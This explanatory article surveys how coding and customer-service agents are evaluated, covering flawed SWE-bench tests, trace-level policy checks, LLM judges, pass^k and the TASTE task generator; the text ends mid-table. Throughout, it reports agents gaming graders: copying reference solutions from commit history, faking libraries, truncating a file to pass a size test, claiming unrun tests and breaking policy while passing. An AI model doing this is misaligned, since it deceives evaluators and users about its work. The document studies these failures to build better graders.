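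Copying can account for a large part of a score. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its coding index in June 2026 because some models were copying from the commit history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

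Blocking the network led some agents to a different shortcut. When they couldn't download a library their code needed, they built a fake version of it outside the files in their patch. The tests passed in the agents' own containers but failed when Dan and colleagues applied the patches in fresh ones, so the team now grades every patch in a fresh container.

Running a coding benchmark in a container doesn't remove what a model has memorized. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its researchers considered almost impossible. The tests for one task require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the parameter's name and roughly which version of Django introduced it. An equally skilled model that hadn't memorized this would almost certainly have failed the tests.

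### OpenAI's two audits

The `edit_only` test runs reliably and accepts the reference solution, but it rejects good repairs. OpenAI has audited two benchmarks for this kind of fault.

The first audit, published in February 2026, found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. In 35.5% of the tasks the tests were too strict, in 18.8% they tested for behaviour missing from the instruction, and 5.1% had other serious problems. Even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, 16% of the whole benchmark would be seriously flawed. That is a lot for a benchmark that human experts had already screened for these faults, with three reviewers per task.

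OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Its instructions include requirements and function names that people added to make the tests fair. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of those tasks in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* and withdrew the recommendation.

An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Two separate reviews then checked the flagged tasks. In one, agents inspected each project, ran its tests and studied why models had failed, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers judged each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between these figures. Neither review covered the 445 tasks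 that the filter did not flag, so both counts leave out any faults it missed. The reviews differed most over tests that check too little, which the engineers picked as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

### Four types of flaw

OpenAI sorted the faults into four types, which these examples from several audits illustrate:

- Overly strict tests accept only one of several good solutions. A date field in Django crashed when someone submitted a very large year, and the issue asks only for the crash to stop. As Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, point out, the hidden test passes only if the code returns exactly the text "0-0-0". A repair that returns the submitted values instead will fail.
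- Underspecified instructions leave out something that the tests check and that a reader couldn't reasonably infer. In OpenAI's first audit, one SymPy task came from a pull request that fixed three faults in the same function. The instruction describes one of them, while the tests cover all three.
- Low-coverage tests let incomplete solutions pass. One task for the forum software NodeBB is to let invited people register without an email address. In both of its tests, the new user still provides one, according to *swe bench pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post that reports an audit of 100 tasks made with the help of Claude.
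- Misleading instructions contradict the tests. For a task from the OpenLibrary project, the instruction calls for a single space where the hidden test expects two, as The Decoder reports.

These flaws arise because nobody wrote the issues and tests as an exam. Developers often write tests after a fix, to confirm that that particular fix works. They can settle unclear points with the person who reported the problem, so the issue's text doesn't need to be complete. A benchmark generator treats the issue as a full description of the task and the tests as a standard for every possible solution. In the NodeBB case, the developers had edited the tests only because a function now took different arguments. According to the LessWrong post, the benchmark's makers may have accepted any change that touched a test file.

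Running the reference solution can't expose any of these flaws, because the developers wrote the tests to fit it. The reference solution can even be wrong. Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, once had a bug that made the condition "is not one of" behave like "is one of". According to the same post, a SWE-Bench Pro task still uses the tests from that time, so an agent passes only if it reproduces the bug.

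### How often tests fail good patches and pass bad ones

Overly strict tests lower scores, and weak tests raise them. To estimate how common overly strict tests are, Aggarwal and Hu gave two LLM judges each task's instruction and tests and asked whether every reasonable fix would pass. They flagged a task only if both models judged that some reasonable fixes would fail. On tasks where earlier evidence had established whether the tests were too strict, this method caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of those with sound ones. Across whole benchmarks, it flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35% of the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The 30 best agents on SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the unflagged ones.

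Flagged tasks might just be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the suspect tests and reran 2,186 patches that had failed them. Of these, 61% passed. That is an upper limit on the share of correct patches, since looser tests also accept some incorrect ones. When the researchers made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, many of them apparently incomplete. If every newly passing patch counted, each of the 30 agents would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, and 28 would change rank.

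For weak tests, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, examined 4,487 attempts that had passed. Their system has an agent list the requirements in the instruction, look for one that the submitted code may break, and write a test for it. The new test counts against the attempt only if:

1. the reference solution passes it,
2. the submitted code fails it, and
3. a second agent agrees that the instruction requires the behaviour.

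By this standard, 34.4% of the passing attempts broke a stated or clearly implied requirement. The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-Bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE. The overall rate mostly reflects DeepSWE, which accounted for almost two thirds of the attempts.

DeepSWE's result is surprising because its makers set out to avoid the faults of old pull requests. Epoch AI describes it as 113 original tasks with hand-written graders that check behaviour, however the agent achieved it. But a hand-written grader checks only what its writers thought of, and long tasks presumably give them more to overlook. In one DeepSWE task, the program has to save a compressed file that is smaller than another. An agent cut off the end of the file, making it unreadable, and passed because the test compared only the sizes.

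The exact rates depend on how strictly the auditing model, GPT-5.5, interpreted the instructions. Yao and colleagues also tried a cheaper method, running a test written for one attempt on all other attempts at the same task. Only about half of the attempts this method rejected had also failed their individual audits, and the two methods disagreed mainly because the instructions were ambiguous. Some of the 34.4% are therefore probably debatable.

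### What repair costs, and what it does to difficulty

Dan and colleagues call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. To bring SWE-Bench Pro closer to this standard, 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the tasks that automated audits had flagged, and a final review covered the whole set. The team changed 391 tasks and discarded 89, which together make up about two thirds of the benchmark. Of the changes, 223 affected only the files that run and read the tests, so this total doesn't contradict OpenAI's estimate of 30%.

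The engineers made sure that the instructions described every behaviour the hidden tests checked, without revealing how the reference solution worked. They changed the instructions rather than the tests, and discarded tasks whose tests were faulty. In one task, the program lists the applications on a Mac. Agents followed the instruction and reported `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. No model had solved this task until the instruction said to drop the `.app` ending, after which all five systems the researchers tried succeeded.

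Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks left in the repaired benchmark, so the tasks, not the models, caused many of the failures on the old version. Memorization may also have raised scores, because the solutions were public before the tested models came out. On a subset of 51 hard tasks, scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but the subset doesn't separate the top four systems.

Other tasks are useless for measurement because they are impossible or trivial. In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built 45,320 Python environments for training coding agents, all of which passed the usual check with the reference solution. They still class one task as unsolvable because the fix doesn't match the issue. The issue calls for checking the full identifier of a saved version, but checking the first seven characters is enough to pass the tests. In a trivial task, the issue names the file to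 edit and the text to change. After using models' attempts to measure difficulty, they kept only about 9,000 environments. The rest don't necessarily have faulty tests, since an easy task can have perfect ones, but they teach a model little and would do little to distinguish between strong agents. Building the environments cost $891,000, and sampling and selecting attempts cost another $576,000.

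### What correct tests leave out

Even flawless tests check only the finished code. Under the standard prompt on the SWE-rebench leaderboard, agents should also reproduce the reported error, confirm that their fix removes it, consider unusual cases and run the existing tests that the change might affect. Before submitting, they must go through this checklist and explain how they handled each item. The main score is the share of tasks solved, so an agent that skips the checklist, or claims to have run tests that it never ran, still gets full credit if its patch passes. The maintainers list following instructions as one of two abilities that the benchmark measures, but failing to follow them lowers the score only if it makes the patch fail the tests. Badertdinov and colleagues have also seen submissions that passed with temporary files left in the project, which a human reviewer might well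 reject.

Coding benchmarks can sometimes make a rule unnecessary. SWE-Bench Pro used to tell agents not to edit the tests. Its grader now restores the test files before running them, so an agent gains nothing by editing them and nobody has to check whether it did. A company can't do the same for a rule such as verifying a customer's identity before paying a refund, so its grader has to read the trace of the agent's actions.

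## Grading an agent by its result, its conduct or a judge's opinion

From here on, the main example is the hardware-procurement manual that Anand and colleagues use. It has three rules for a request:

- If the item is in stock, the agent assigns a warehouse picker and creates no purchase order.
- If the item is out of stock but can arrive within seven days, the agent places a priority order.
- If delivery would take longer, the agent looks for a refurbished unit in the company's legacy portal. It places a standard order only if none has turned up after 24 hours.

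An agent can't tell which rule applies until it has checked the stock, so it has to do that first.

In one scenario, Maya Torres needs a monitor, the warehouse has one, and nobody has ordered anything yet. The table shows three ways an agent might handle her request, with simplified tool calls, and how three kinds of grader would assess each.

| Agent | Trace | Final state | Trace-level checks | LLM judge |
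|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | `check_inventory(monitor)`, `assign_warehouse_picker(monitor)` | pass | pass | probably pass |
| Guessing | `assign_warehouse_picker(monitor)` | pass | fail | uncertain |
| Buying | `check_inventory(monitor)`, `create_purchase_order(monitor)` | fail | fail | uncertain |

The target state has one picker assigned and no purchase order. The trace-level checks require the agent to check stock and then assign a picker, and they forbid any purchase order. The last column is a guess because an LLM judge follows no fixed rule, but experiments with judges suggest that both faulty traces could pass.

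The guessing agent got the right result only because the monitor happened to be in stock. If it had been out of stock, the same guess would have sent someone to get a monitor that wasn't there.

### Comparing the final state with a target

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, made final-state grading the usual method for customer-service agents. Their benchmark, tau-bench, has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. In each, a language model plays the customer, and the agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database. The score for an attempt is

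`r = r_action × r_output`

Here `r_action` is 1 if the final database is identical to the target, and `r_output` is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required text. Each is otherwise 0, so the agent has to satisfy both conditions.

In one retail task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If she can only do one of these, she wants whichever saves her more, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if returning the bottle is the only change it makes to the database and its messages include "54.04" and "41.64". It can look up anything, in any order.

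This method needs tasks with exactly one right final state. If the instruction didn't say which card should receive the refund, the simulated customer might choose a different one each time. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each retail task more than 40 times and checked those with low success rates for ambiguities. They also acknowledge that an agent might score 1 without succeeding. The policy requires the agent to ask the customer to confirm before it returns the bottle, but an agent that skipped this step could still pass.

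Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, added a telecom domain in which the simulated customer also has tools, such as a switch for the phone's airplane mode. A task in tau2-bench can use any of five criteria:

- the final database matches the target
- particular facts hold in the final state, for example that the phone has service
- the agent told the customer the required information
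- the trace contains every call in the reference solution
- a statement in plain language is true of the conversation, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue"

Telecom tasks use only the criterion about particular facts. This allows different ways of fixing a phone, but an agent that restored service and also made an unnecessary change could pass if no criterion covered that change. For airline and retail tasks, *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) defines success as a correct database plus the required information. Keren and colleagues note that the main score for most tasks excludes the checks on communication and individual calls.

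The final state also depends on the simulated customer. Barres and colleagues had people review conversations and found that a mistake by the customer had prevented success in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of retail ones and 6% of telecom ones. These conversations still count as failures by the agent.

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) grades an agent by what it changed. Its 224 tasks use copies of office services such as Slack and Google Calendar. The grader compares the state before and after an attempt, lists every record that the agent added, deleted or modified, and checks this list against a description of what should have changed. Any unexplained change fails the attempt, except in fields that the task specifies should be ignored, such as timestamps. An unrelated change would also fail in tau-bench, which requires the whole database to be identical to the target,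 although Pysklo and colleagues say that tau-bench doesn't check for such changes. The advantage of Agent-Diff's method is that a task's author can describe the expected changes without specifying an entire database.

They prefer checking the database's final state to matching the agent's calls against an expected sequence, but this check can't detect whether the agent read a file, because reading doesn't change the database. In one of their tasks, the agent must delete a misplaced copy of a document, read the other copy, and add the tag "Latin_America" if it mentions Argentina. If the document does mention Argentina, an agent that added the tag without reading it would leave the same final state as one that followed the instruction.

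### How often agents reach the right result the wrong way

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of misleading success. In a false success, the agent says it has finished but the database shows that it hasn't, so final-state grading catches the error. In a corrupt success, the agent breaks the rules but leaves the database in the correct state, so final-state grading passes it.

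The range of 27–78% for tau-bench comes from Cao and colleagues, who had an LLM judge look for corrupt successes. *PolicyGuide* (2026) instead uses a mechanical test. Among attempts that passed, it counts the database changes that the agent made without first doing a lookup the policy required. A simple agent skipped a required lookup for 25.4% of the changes in airline tasks and 47.6% in retail tasks. An earlier study by Rabinovich and colleagues, cited in Im's *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), found hidden policy violations in 8–17% of such changes in the airline domain. The figures vary with the agent and with what counts as a required lookup, but even the lowest is high for a company that relies on those lookups.

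*Willful Disobedience* found at least one violation in 48 of 58 traces with a perfect tau2-bench score. In 128 of all 140 traces from the same model, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message. The policy forbids this, but it often makes no difference to the customer.

### A language for checking conduct

Anand and colleagues write trace-level checks in a small formal language. A language model generates the checks from the manual, but grading an agent with them needs no model. The language has these checks:

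| Check | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `call(t, a)` | The agent called tool `t` with arguments `a` |
| `no_call(t, a)` | The agent never made such a call |
| `or(A, B)` | At least one of the two conditions holds |
| `after(A, B)` | If `A` happens, `B` must have happened earlier |
| `before(A, B)` | If `A` happens, `B` must happen later |
| `follows(A, B)` | Both happen, with `A` later than `B` |
| `precedes(A, B)` | Both happen, with `A` earlier than `B` |

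An argument that a check leaves out can have any value, so `no_call(create_purchase_order)` forbids every purchase order, whatever the item.

For Maya's monitor, the checks could be:

- `call(check_inventory, monitor)`
- `call(assign_warehouse_picker, monitor)`
- `precedes(check_inventory, assign_warehouse_picker)`
- `no_call(create_purchase_order)`

The careful agent passes all four. The guessing agent fails the first and third, and the buying agent fails all but the first. These results also show what the other two did wrong. An agent that checks the stock twice still passes, because nothing forbids it.

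In this language, `before(check_inventory, assign_warehouse_picker)` applies only if the agent checks the stock, so the guessing agent satisfies it by never checking, even though "check the stock before assigning a picker" in ordinary English requires the check. The next table shows the results of the ordering checks on six short traces, where "check" means the stock check and "assign" means assigning a picker.

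| Trace | `after(assign, check)` | `before(check, assign)` | `precedes(check, assign)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| check, assign | pass | pass | pass |
| assign, check | fail | fail | fail |
| assign | fail | pass | fail |
| check | pass | fail | fail |
| no calls | pass | pass | fail |
| assign, check, assign | fail | pass | pass |

An agent that makes no calls satisfies both `after` and `before` but fails `precedes` and `follows(assign, check)`. The conditional forms, `after` and `before`, suit actions that the manual permits but doesn't require. If an item is out of stock with a long delivery time, `after(create_purchase_order, check_legacy_portal)` allows the agent not to order, but if it does order, it must check the portal first. `precedes` and `follows` suit steps that the agent must carry out.

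The last row shows a less obvious weakness of `precedes`. Under Anand and colleagues' formula, one pair of calls in the right order satisfies it. An agent could assign a picker without checking the stock, then check the stock, assign a picker again, and still pass. Adding `after(assign, check)` prevents this because it applies to every picker the agent assigns.

The ordering forms can also prohibit calls. If a tool can't be called before or after another call to the same tool, the agent can use it only once. That makes sense for surgery, which appears in one of the manuals Anand and colleagues use, but would be too strict for a harmless lookup.

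### Other ways to grade conduct

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentOrca*, grade both result and conduct. Their benchmark, later renamed SOPBench, has 663 tasks in five domains, including banking and a motor-vehicle office. They wrote each rule twice, in plain language for the agent and as code for the grader. An agent passes a task only if it meets three conditions:

1. It never performed an action whose requirements were unmet.
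2. The final database matches the one produced by a program that enforces the rules.
3. It made all the required verifications before acting. The grader tests this with a directed graph, in which arrows show which verification each action depends on.

Before scheduling a driving test, for example, the agent must verify that the person is at least 16 and has passed the knowledge test. If the person happens to be eligible, an agent that skips both checks will meet the first two conditions but fail the third. Li and colleagues added the graph to catch this kind of guessing. A language model generated the individual cases, but people designed the environments and rules, so covering a new domain takes considerable work.

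The similarly named *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) comes from a team at Amazon, which used a language model, with human checks at each stage, to produce 1,811 tasks in ten industries. The data behind each task include the inputs and outputs of every tool, the decision path and the final outcome. Anand and colleagues classify SOP-Bench as a benchmark that grades traces without an LLM judge. Nandi and colleagues tested two agent designs, which succeeded on averages of 27% and 48% of tasks.

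### Where trace-level checks fall short

A correct order of calls doesn't prove that the agent used what it learned. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of agents working under long, standing documents, reports that agents frequently run a required check and then act against its result. Maya's buying agent does this when it finds a monitor in stock and orders another. It would still pass a test that the stock lookup came before the purchase order. The grader also needs `no_call(create_purchase_order)`. The task can include that test only because the scenario fixes whether the monitor is in stock.

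Rules about totals are harder to check. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows in which every step passes its own check but the whole breaks the policy. Suppose a manual requires approval for spending over $2,000, and an agent makes three separate $900 purchases without approval. The check language cannot add up amounts across calls. A final-state grader could catch the violation by totaling the orders in the database, which is one reason to use both methods.

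The checks can also be incomplete. Anand and colleagues print a generated task in which an employee needs a laptop that is in stock. Its four checks require a picker and the right delivery options, and forbid a purchase order and a visit to the legacy portal, but none requires the agent to confirm that the laptop is in stock. The manual doesn't directly tell the agent to do so either, since it begins with what to do if the item is in stock. The agent probably has to look up the laptop anyway, because the call that assigns a picker must include an item number that isn't in the request. But an agent that already had the number and guessed the rest would still pass.

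### How reliable LLM judges are

An LLM judge needs neither a target state nor a list of checks, so companies can use one on real conversations where nobody has prepared an answer. Im tested whether an LLM judge gives the same results as tau2-bench's own grading. The judge graded 2,160 airline and retail attempts twice and gave the same verdict both times on 98.2% of them. It agreed with the benchmark's grading on only 56.2%, compared with the 50% expected from random pass/fail verdicts.

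Two people also labelled 120 of the attempts by hand. In 11 of these, the agent changed the database when the policy didn't allow any change. In one case, it cancelled a reservation it should have refused to cancel, and the conversation ended politely.

| Grader | Forbidden changes caught, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| LLM judge, with or without the policy | 0 or 1 |
| Stronger LLM judge | 5 |
| Stronger LLM judge with the policy | 11, but it failed most of the correct attempts |
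| Rule comparing whether a change was expected with whether one occurred | 11 |

Eleven cases are too few to estimate rates precisely, but the weaker judge clearly failed. It did no better with the full transcript, so a lack of information wasn't the only problem. The stronger judge, when given the policy, caught everything, but partly because it rejected far too much.

The rule in the last row is a very simple trace-level check. Im presents it as a minimum that other graders should match. It depends on knowing whether a change was expected, which the benchmark specifies but a company usually doesn't know in advance for a real request. It also ignores what the change was. Maya's buying agent would pass because the task required some change to the database and the agent made one.

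Other studies also report errors by judges. Im cites work by Mohammadi in which judges found only 45% of the defects in traces whose final answer was correct. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that judges misclassify 9–24% of attempts at phone tasks, enough to distort a ranking of agents.

The wording of the policy also affects the verdict. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded policies without changing their content and had judges evaluate the same traces again. Up to 9.1% of verdicts changed, beyond the changes that occur when a judge repeats an evaluation with the same wording. Between 18% and 43% of the changed verdicts were on unambiguous cases.

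Judges do better on narrow questions. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared their verdicts with the majority verdict of three people on 200 samples of coding agents' work. The judges agreed well with the majority on questions about reading files, damaging the environment and exhausting resources. They struggled to judge whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action in a long log and working out the combined effect.

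### Duties that no tool-call check can express

One of the manuals used by Anand and colleagues says that airline cabin crews should not inform passengers of a bomb threat. The agent has a tool for making announcements, but the rule `no_call(make_announcement)` would also stop it from asking passengers to fasten their seat belts. Forbidding the exact announcement "We have received a bomb threat" would be nearly useless, since the agent could say the same thing in other words. Checking the final state wouldn't help either, unless someone assessed what the announcement meant.

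Many duties in customer service also concern what the agent says. Cao and colleagues divide procedural integrity into four questions:

- Did the agent's actions comply with the policy?
- Did it describe the policy correctly?
- Did it really do what it said it had done?
- Did it report data such as prices and dates correctly?

Only the first concerns actions alone. Cao and colleagues analysed 131 corrupt successes by hand and found that most of the faults of one model, Mistral-Large-3, were false statements about data or policy. A grader that checked only the model's tool calls would have missed these statements.

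This is the best case for using an LLM judge. A program can extract the announcements from the trace and ask the judge whether any of them reveals a bomb threat. The judge then has a short text and a single question, much like the questions on which judges agreed with people. A program can also find the call that returned Mei's water bottle, and the judge can read the preceding messages and decide whether she had agreed to the return. Some statements don't need a judge, since a program can compare a price in a message with the price a tool returned.

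The judge should not be able to override the other graders. If the trace shows a forbidden purchase order, the attempt fails, however well the agent explained it. The judge's mistakes then affect only the duties assigned to it, though its accuracy on those must still be measured against human labels. None of these graders can determine which reading is correct when a manual allows several. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) finds this problem in both outcome-based and procedure-based grading.

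### Scores from repeated runs

Researchers estimate pass@k and pass^k from repeated runs of a task. Suppose an agent attempts Maya's request five times and succeeds three times. There are ten ways to choose two of the five runs. In three of these pairs both runs succeeded, in six only one did, and in one both failed. The estimates for two attempts are therefore:

- pass@2 = 9/10 = 0.9, the chance that at least one succeeds
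- pass^2 = 3/10 = 0.3, the chance that both succeed

In general, with `c` successes in `n` runs, and `C(n, k)` for the number of ways to choose `k` runs out of `n`:

`pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)`

`pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)`

A benchmark averages these values over all its tasks. Squaring the success rate of 0.6 would give 0.36 for pass^2, but this overestimates on average. A success rate from only a few runs is noisy, and lucky runs raise its square more than equally unlucky runs lower it.

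pass@k suits a developer who can try several solutions and keep one that works. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for customer service, where every request has to go right. In their retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on one attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If every task had been equally difficult, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the model must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

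Random and consistent grading errors affect these scores differently. If a grader wrongly fails a random 5% of correct attempts, a perfect agent's pass^5 drops to about 77%. If it makes the same mistake every time, as Im's highly consistent judge tended to, more runs will not reveal the mistake. An agent that always breaks the same rule can then get a perfect pass^5 if the grader always misses the violation.

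## Generating tool-use tasks from sequences of tool calls

Final-state grading requires a target database for every task. Benchmark developers usually get one by writing a story and then working out which tool calls resolve it, as Yao and colleagues did for tau-bench. They wrote an instruction for the simulated customer, had an agent attempt the task, read the trace, and reworded the instruction until it allowed only one outcome. They could then copy the agent's calls as the reference solution.

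With this method, authors think of customer requests, such as cancelling or changing a flight, without deciding which combinations of tools to cover, and the same few tools keep turning up. Keren and colleagues measured this repetition on a corrected version of tau2-bench. They reduced each reference solution to its tool sequence, which is the list of tool names in order, without arguments. The 50 airline tasks have only 30 different tool sequences, averaging fewer than three calls. With more than a dozen tools, well over a hundred different pairs of consecutive calls are possible, but the reference solutions contain only 20. Agents' shortest successful attempts at the same tasks contain 41, because the reference solutions leave out many lookups.

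The telecom tasks are more varied, with 94 different sequences in 114 tasks, because Barres and colleagues built them from small phone problems instead of starting from stories. They defined 15 groups of these problems. Each problem comes with functions that cause it, tool calls that fix it, and checks that confirm it is gone. A program picks at most one problem from each group and combines them, which gives 2,285 possible tasks. But people had to write all the small problems first.

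### Sampling the sequence first

Keren and colleagues' generator, TASTE (Task Synthesis from Tool Sequence Evolution), reverses the usual order by first picking a tool sequence and then having language models invent a customer who needs it. Others had already started from sequences, mostly to make training data. *AutoForge* (2025), for example, draws sequences by random walks on a graph of tools and merges them into more complex ones. TASTE is meant to make benchmarks that cover many combinations of tools.

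Most random sequences make no sense, such as one that cancels a reservation and then adds bags to it. TASTE learns which tools can follow which with an n-gram model, an old method for predicting the next word in a text from the few words before it. Here the words are tools, and the model looks at the previous two. It keeps two tables of counts, `C⁺` for sequences that an LLM judge found plausible and `C⁻` for those it found implausible. For a context `ctx` (the previous two tools) and a candidate next tool `t`:

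`S⁺(t) = (C⁺(ctx, t) + λ₀) / (total of C⁺ for ctx + N·λ₀)`

`S⁻(t) = (C⁻(ctx, t) + λ₀) / (total of C⁻ for ctx + N·λ₀)`

`P(t) ∝ (S⁺(t) / S⁻(t)^λ)^e`

`N` is the number of tools. The constant `λ₀`, set to 0.1, keeps a tool that has never appeared in this context from scoring zero. `λ` controls how much the implausible sequences count, and Keren and colleagues set it to 1. The exponent `e` starts at 3 and falls towards 1 during training. A higher `e` gives more weight to the highest-scoring tools.

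Suppose there are 10 tools, and the agent has just looked up a reservation and cancelled it. The next call might be `send_certificate`, which compensates the customer, or `update_reservation_flights`. In these invented counts, the context has occurred 19 times in plausible sequences and 9 times in implausible ones:

| Next tool | `C⁺` | `C⁻` | `S⁺` | `S⁻` | `S⁺/S⁻` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `send_certificate` | 6 | 1 | 6.1/20 = 0.305 | 1.1/10 = 0.11 | 2.77 |
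| `update_reservation_flights` | 2 | 7 | 2.1/20 = 0.105 | 7.1/10 = 0.71 | 0.15 |

If these were the only candidates and the exponent were 1, the model would select the certificate 95% of the time, compared with 74% using the plausible counts alone. Changing a flight after a cancellation keeps a small chance of being selected, since the customer may have two reservations. A tool that had never followed this context in either table would score 0.005/0.01 = 0.5, so an untried continuation is more likely to be selected than one that has usually failed.

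Training starts with the tool sequences of the existing tasks. TASTE then tries 3,000 times to sample a new sequence of up to 15 calls. The LLM judge checks each sequence against the domain's policy and decides whether a realistic customer could lead to it. For example, it rejects a cancellation with no earlier lookup of the reservation, or any call after the agent has transferred the customer to a human. If the judge accepts the sequence, every run of three tools in it goes into `C⁺`. If it rejects the sequence, it also marks the faulty calls, and only the runs that end in a faulty call go into `C⁻`, which keeps the valid parts of the sequence out of `C⁻`.

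In the airline domain, the judge accepted 6.7% of sequences whose tools were chosen uniformly at random. It accepted 16.7% of sequences from a model trained only on the existing tasks, and 86.7% after full training. Leaving the implausible sequences out of training lowered the rate by 10 points after 400 attempts and by 20 points after 800. All these rates are multiples of one thirtieth, so they may come from samples of only 30 sequences. They also measure only how often an LLM judge accepts a sequence, and the model was trained on such a judge's verdicts.

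A simpler method is to ask a language model for sequences directly. Keren and colleagues tried this with GPT-6 Luna, giving it the airline policy, the tools and the existing sequences. In samples of 100 sequences each, GPT-6 Luna had 56 distinct sequences and TASTE had 68. GPT-6 Luna spread its calls slightly more evenly over the tools, but it repeated the same combinations much more often. The researchers didn't check how many of these sequences were plausible.

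### Choosing which sequences to keep

TASTE draws 2,000 different sequences from the trained model and groups them into one cluster for each task the benchmark needs, with 50 for airline and 114 each for retail and telecom. From each cluster it keeps the medoid, the sequence with the smallest total distance to the others in the cluster, which favours typical patterns over unusual ones.

The distance is a weighted edit distance, the cheapest way to turn one sequence into another:

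- Replacing a tool with one that does a similar job costs 0.33.
- Replacing it with another tool of the same type costs 0.66. The types are tools that read the database and tools that change it.
- Replacing it with a tool of the other type costs 1, as does inserting or deleting a tool.

In an example sequence, the agent looks up a reservation, searches for direct flights and changes the booking. A sequence that searches for one-stop flights instead is at a distance of 0.33. A sequence that cancels the booking instead of changing it is at 0.66, because cancelling and changing are different jobs that both alter the database. If it also skips the search, the distance is 1.66. When Keren and colleagues gave every edit the same weight, sequences with different purposes often ended up in the same cluster.

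The program counts two tools as doing a similar job if their names match up to the first underscore. This crude rule treats `get_user_details` and `get_reservation_details` as near equivalents. The LLM judge then checks each medoid again, and if it rejects one, TASTE tries the next closest member of the cluster.

### Writing the task and checking that it can be solved

A language model then writes an instruction for the simulated customer and fills in the arguments of every call. In a separate request, the model generates the database records that the calls need. One airline sequence has ten calls. The agent looks up a customer and a reservation, searches for one-stop flights and changes the booking. It then lists the airports, looks up a reservation and the customer again, changes the baggage, searches for direct flights and sends a certificate.

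The model turned this sequence into a story about a customer called Liam Cohen, who moves a delayed flight to another day, asks which airports the airline serves, adds two bags to another booking, asks about flights for a possible later trip, and requests a $50 certificate for the delay. Cohen also asks the agent to recheck his membership level, to explain the second lookup of the customer. In a retail task, the customer asks for the list of product categories three times, once claiming to have closed it by accident. Real customers rarely make such requests, which result from fitting a story to a sequence of tool calls.

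Simple programs check that the records exist and that the reference calls run without errors, and a language model checks the task against the policy. These checks can't show whether the instruction contains everything the agent needs, so TASTE has another agent, the verifier, attempt the task in conversation with the simulated customer.

The verifier gets the reference calls as hints, but in shuffled order and with about 30% of each call's arguments missing. Complete hints would let it copy the calls without learning anything from the customer, so a task with a useless instruction would pass. With no hints, it might fail a sound task just because the task was hard. If the verifier fails, a language model tries to repair the task. After repeated failures, TASTE switches to another sequence from the same cluster.

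Keren and colleagues tested the verifier on original tau2-bench tasks, some of which other researchers had since corrected. They treated a task as defective if those researchers had changed an action or substantially rewritten the instruction.

| Domain | Valid tasks | Defective tasks | Share of valid tasks that passed | Share of passing tasks that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 42 | 8 | 75% | 100% |
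| Retail | 77 | 9 | 83% | 97% |

Keren and colleagues conclude that a task that passes is almost certainly valid, but the retail figures imply that two of the nine defective tasks passed. The last column looks good partly because nine in ten of the retail tasks were valid. If half of the newly generated tasks were defective, then at the same pass rates about one in five of the tasks that passed would be defective. The true share is probably lower, because the earlier checks presumably remove many defects before the verifier runs, but they don't measure it.

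### Making the task harder

The tasks at this stage are deliberately clear, with cooperative customers. For each call that changes the database, a stronger language model then plans how the customer could mislead the agent into getting it wrong. It can choose from a list of tactics, such as lying about a fact in the database, withholding information or demanding something the policy forbids. The model also adds decoy records, such as a fully booked flight on the route the customer wants, and rewrites the instruction. The reference calls stay the same, and the customer must eventually accept the right outcome, so a careful agent can still succeed.

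In the harder version of his task, Cohen gives no reservation numbers and has a second, similar booking to Newark. He insists on paying with a card that isn't on file, claims a higher membership level than he has, and demands $150 for the delay. The verifier attempts each rewritten task again. If the task keeps failing, TASTE tries a milder version and finally returns to the clear one.

The whole benchmark of 278 tasks cost $725 to generate, about $2.50 per task plus $10 per domain for the sequences.

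### How far scores fell

Keren and colleagues tested 11 pairs of an agent model and a model playing the customer. This gives 33 comparisons between the old and new tasks across the three domains. Scores fell in 31 of them, stayed the same in one and rose in one. Here are some of the success rates on a single attempt, with the old tasks first:

| Agent | Simulated customer | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
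|---|---|---|---|---|
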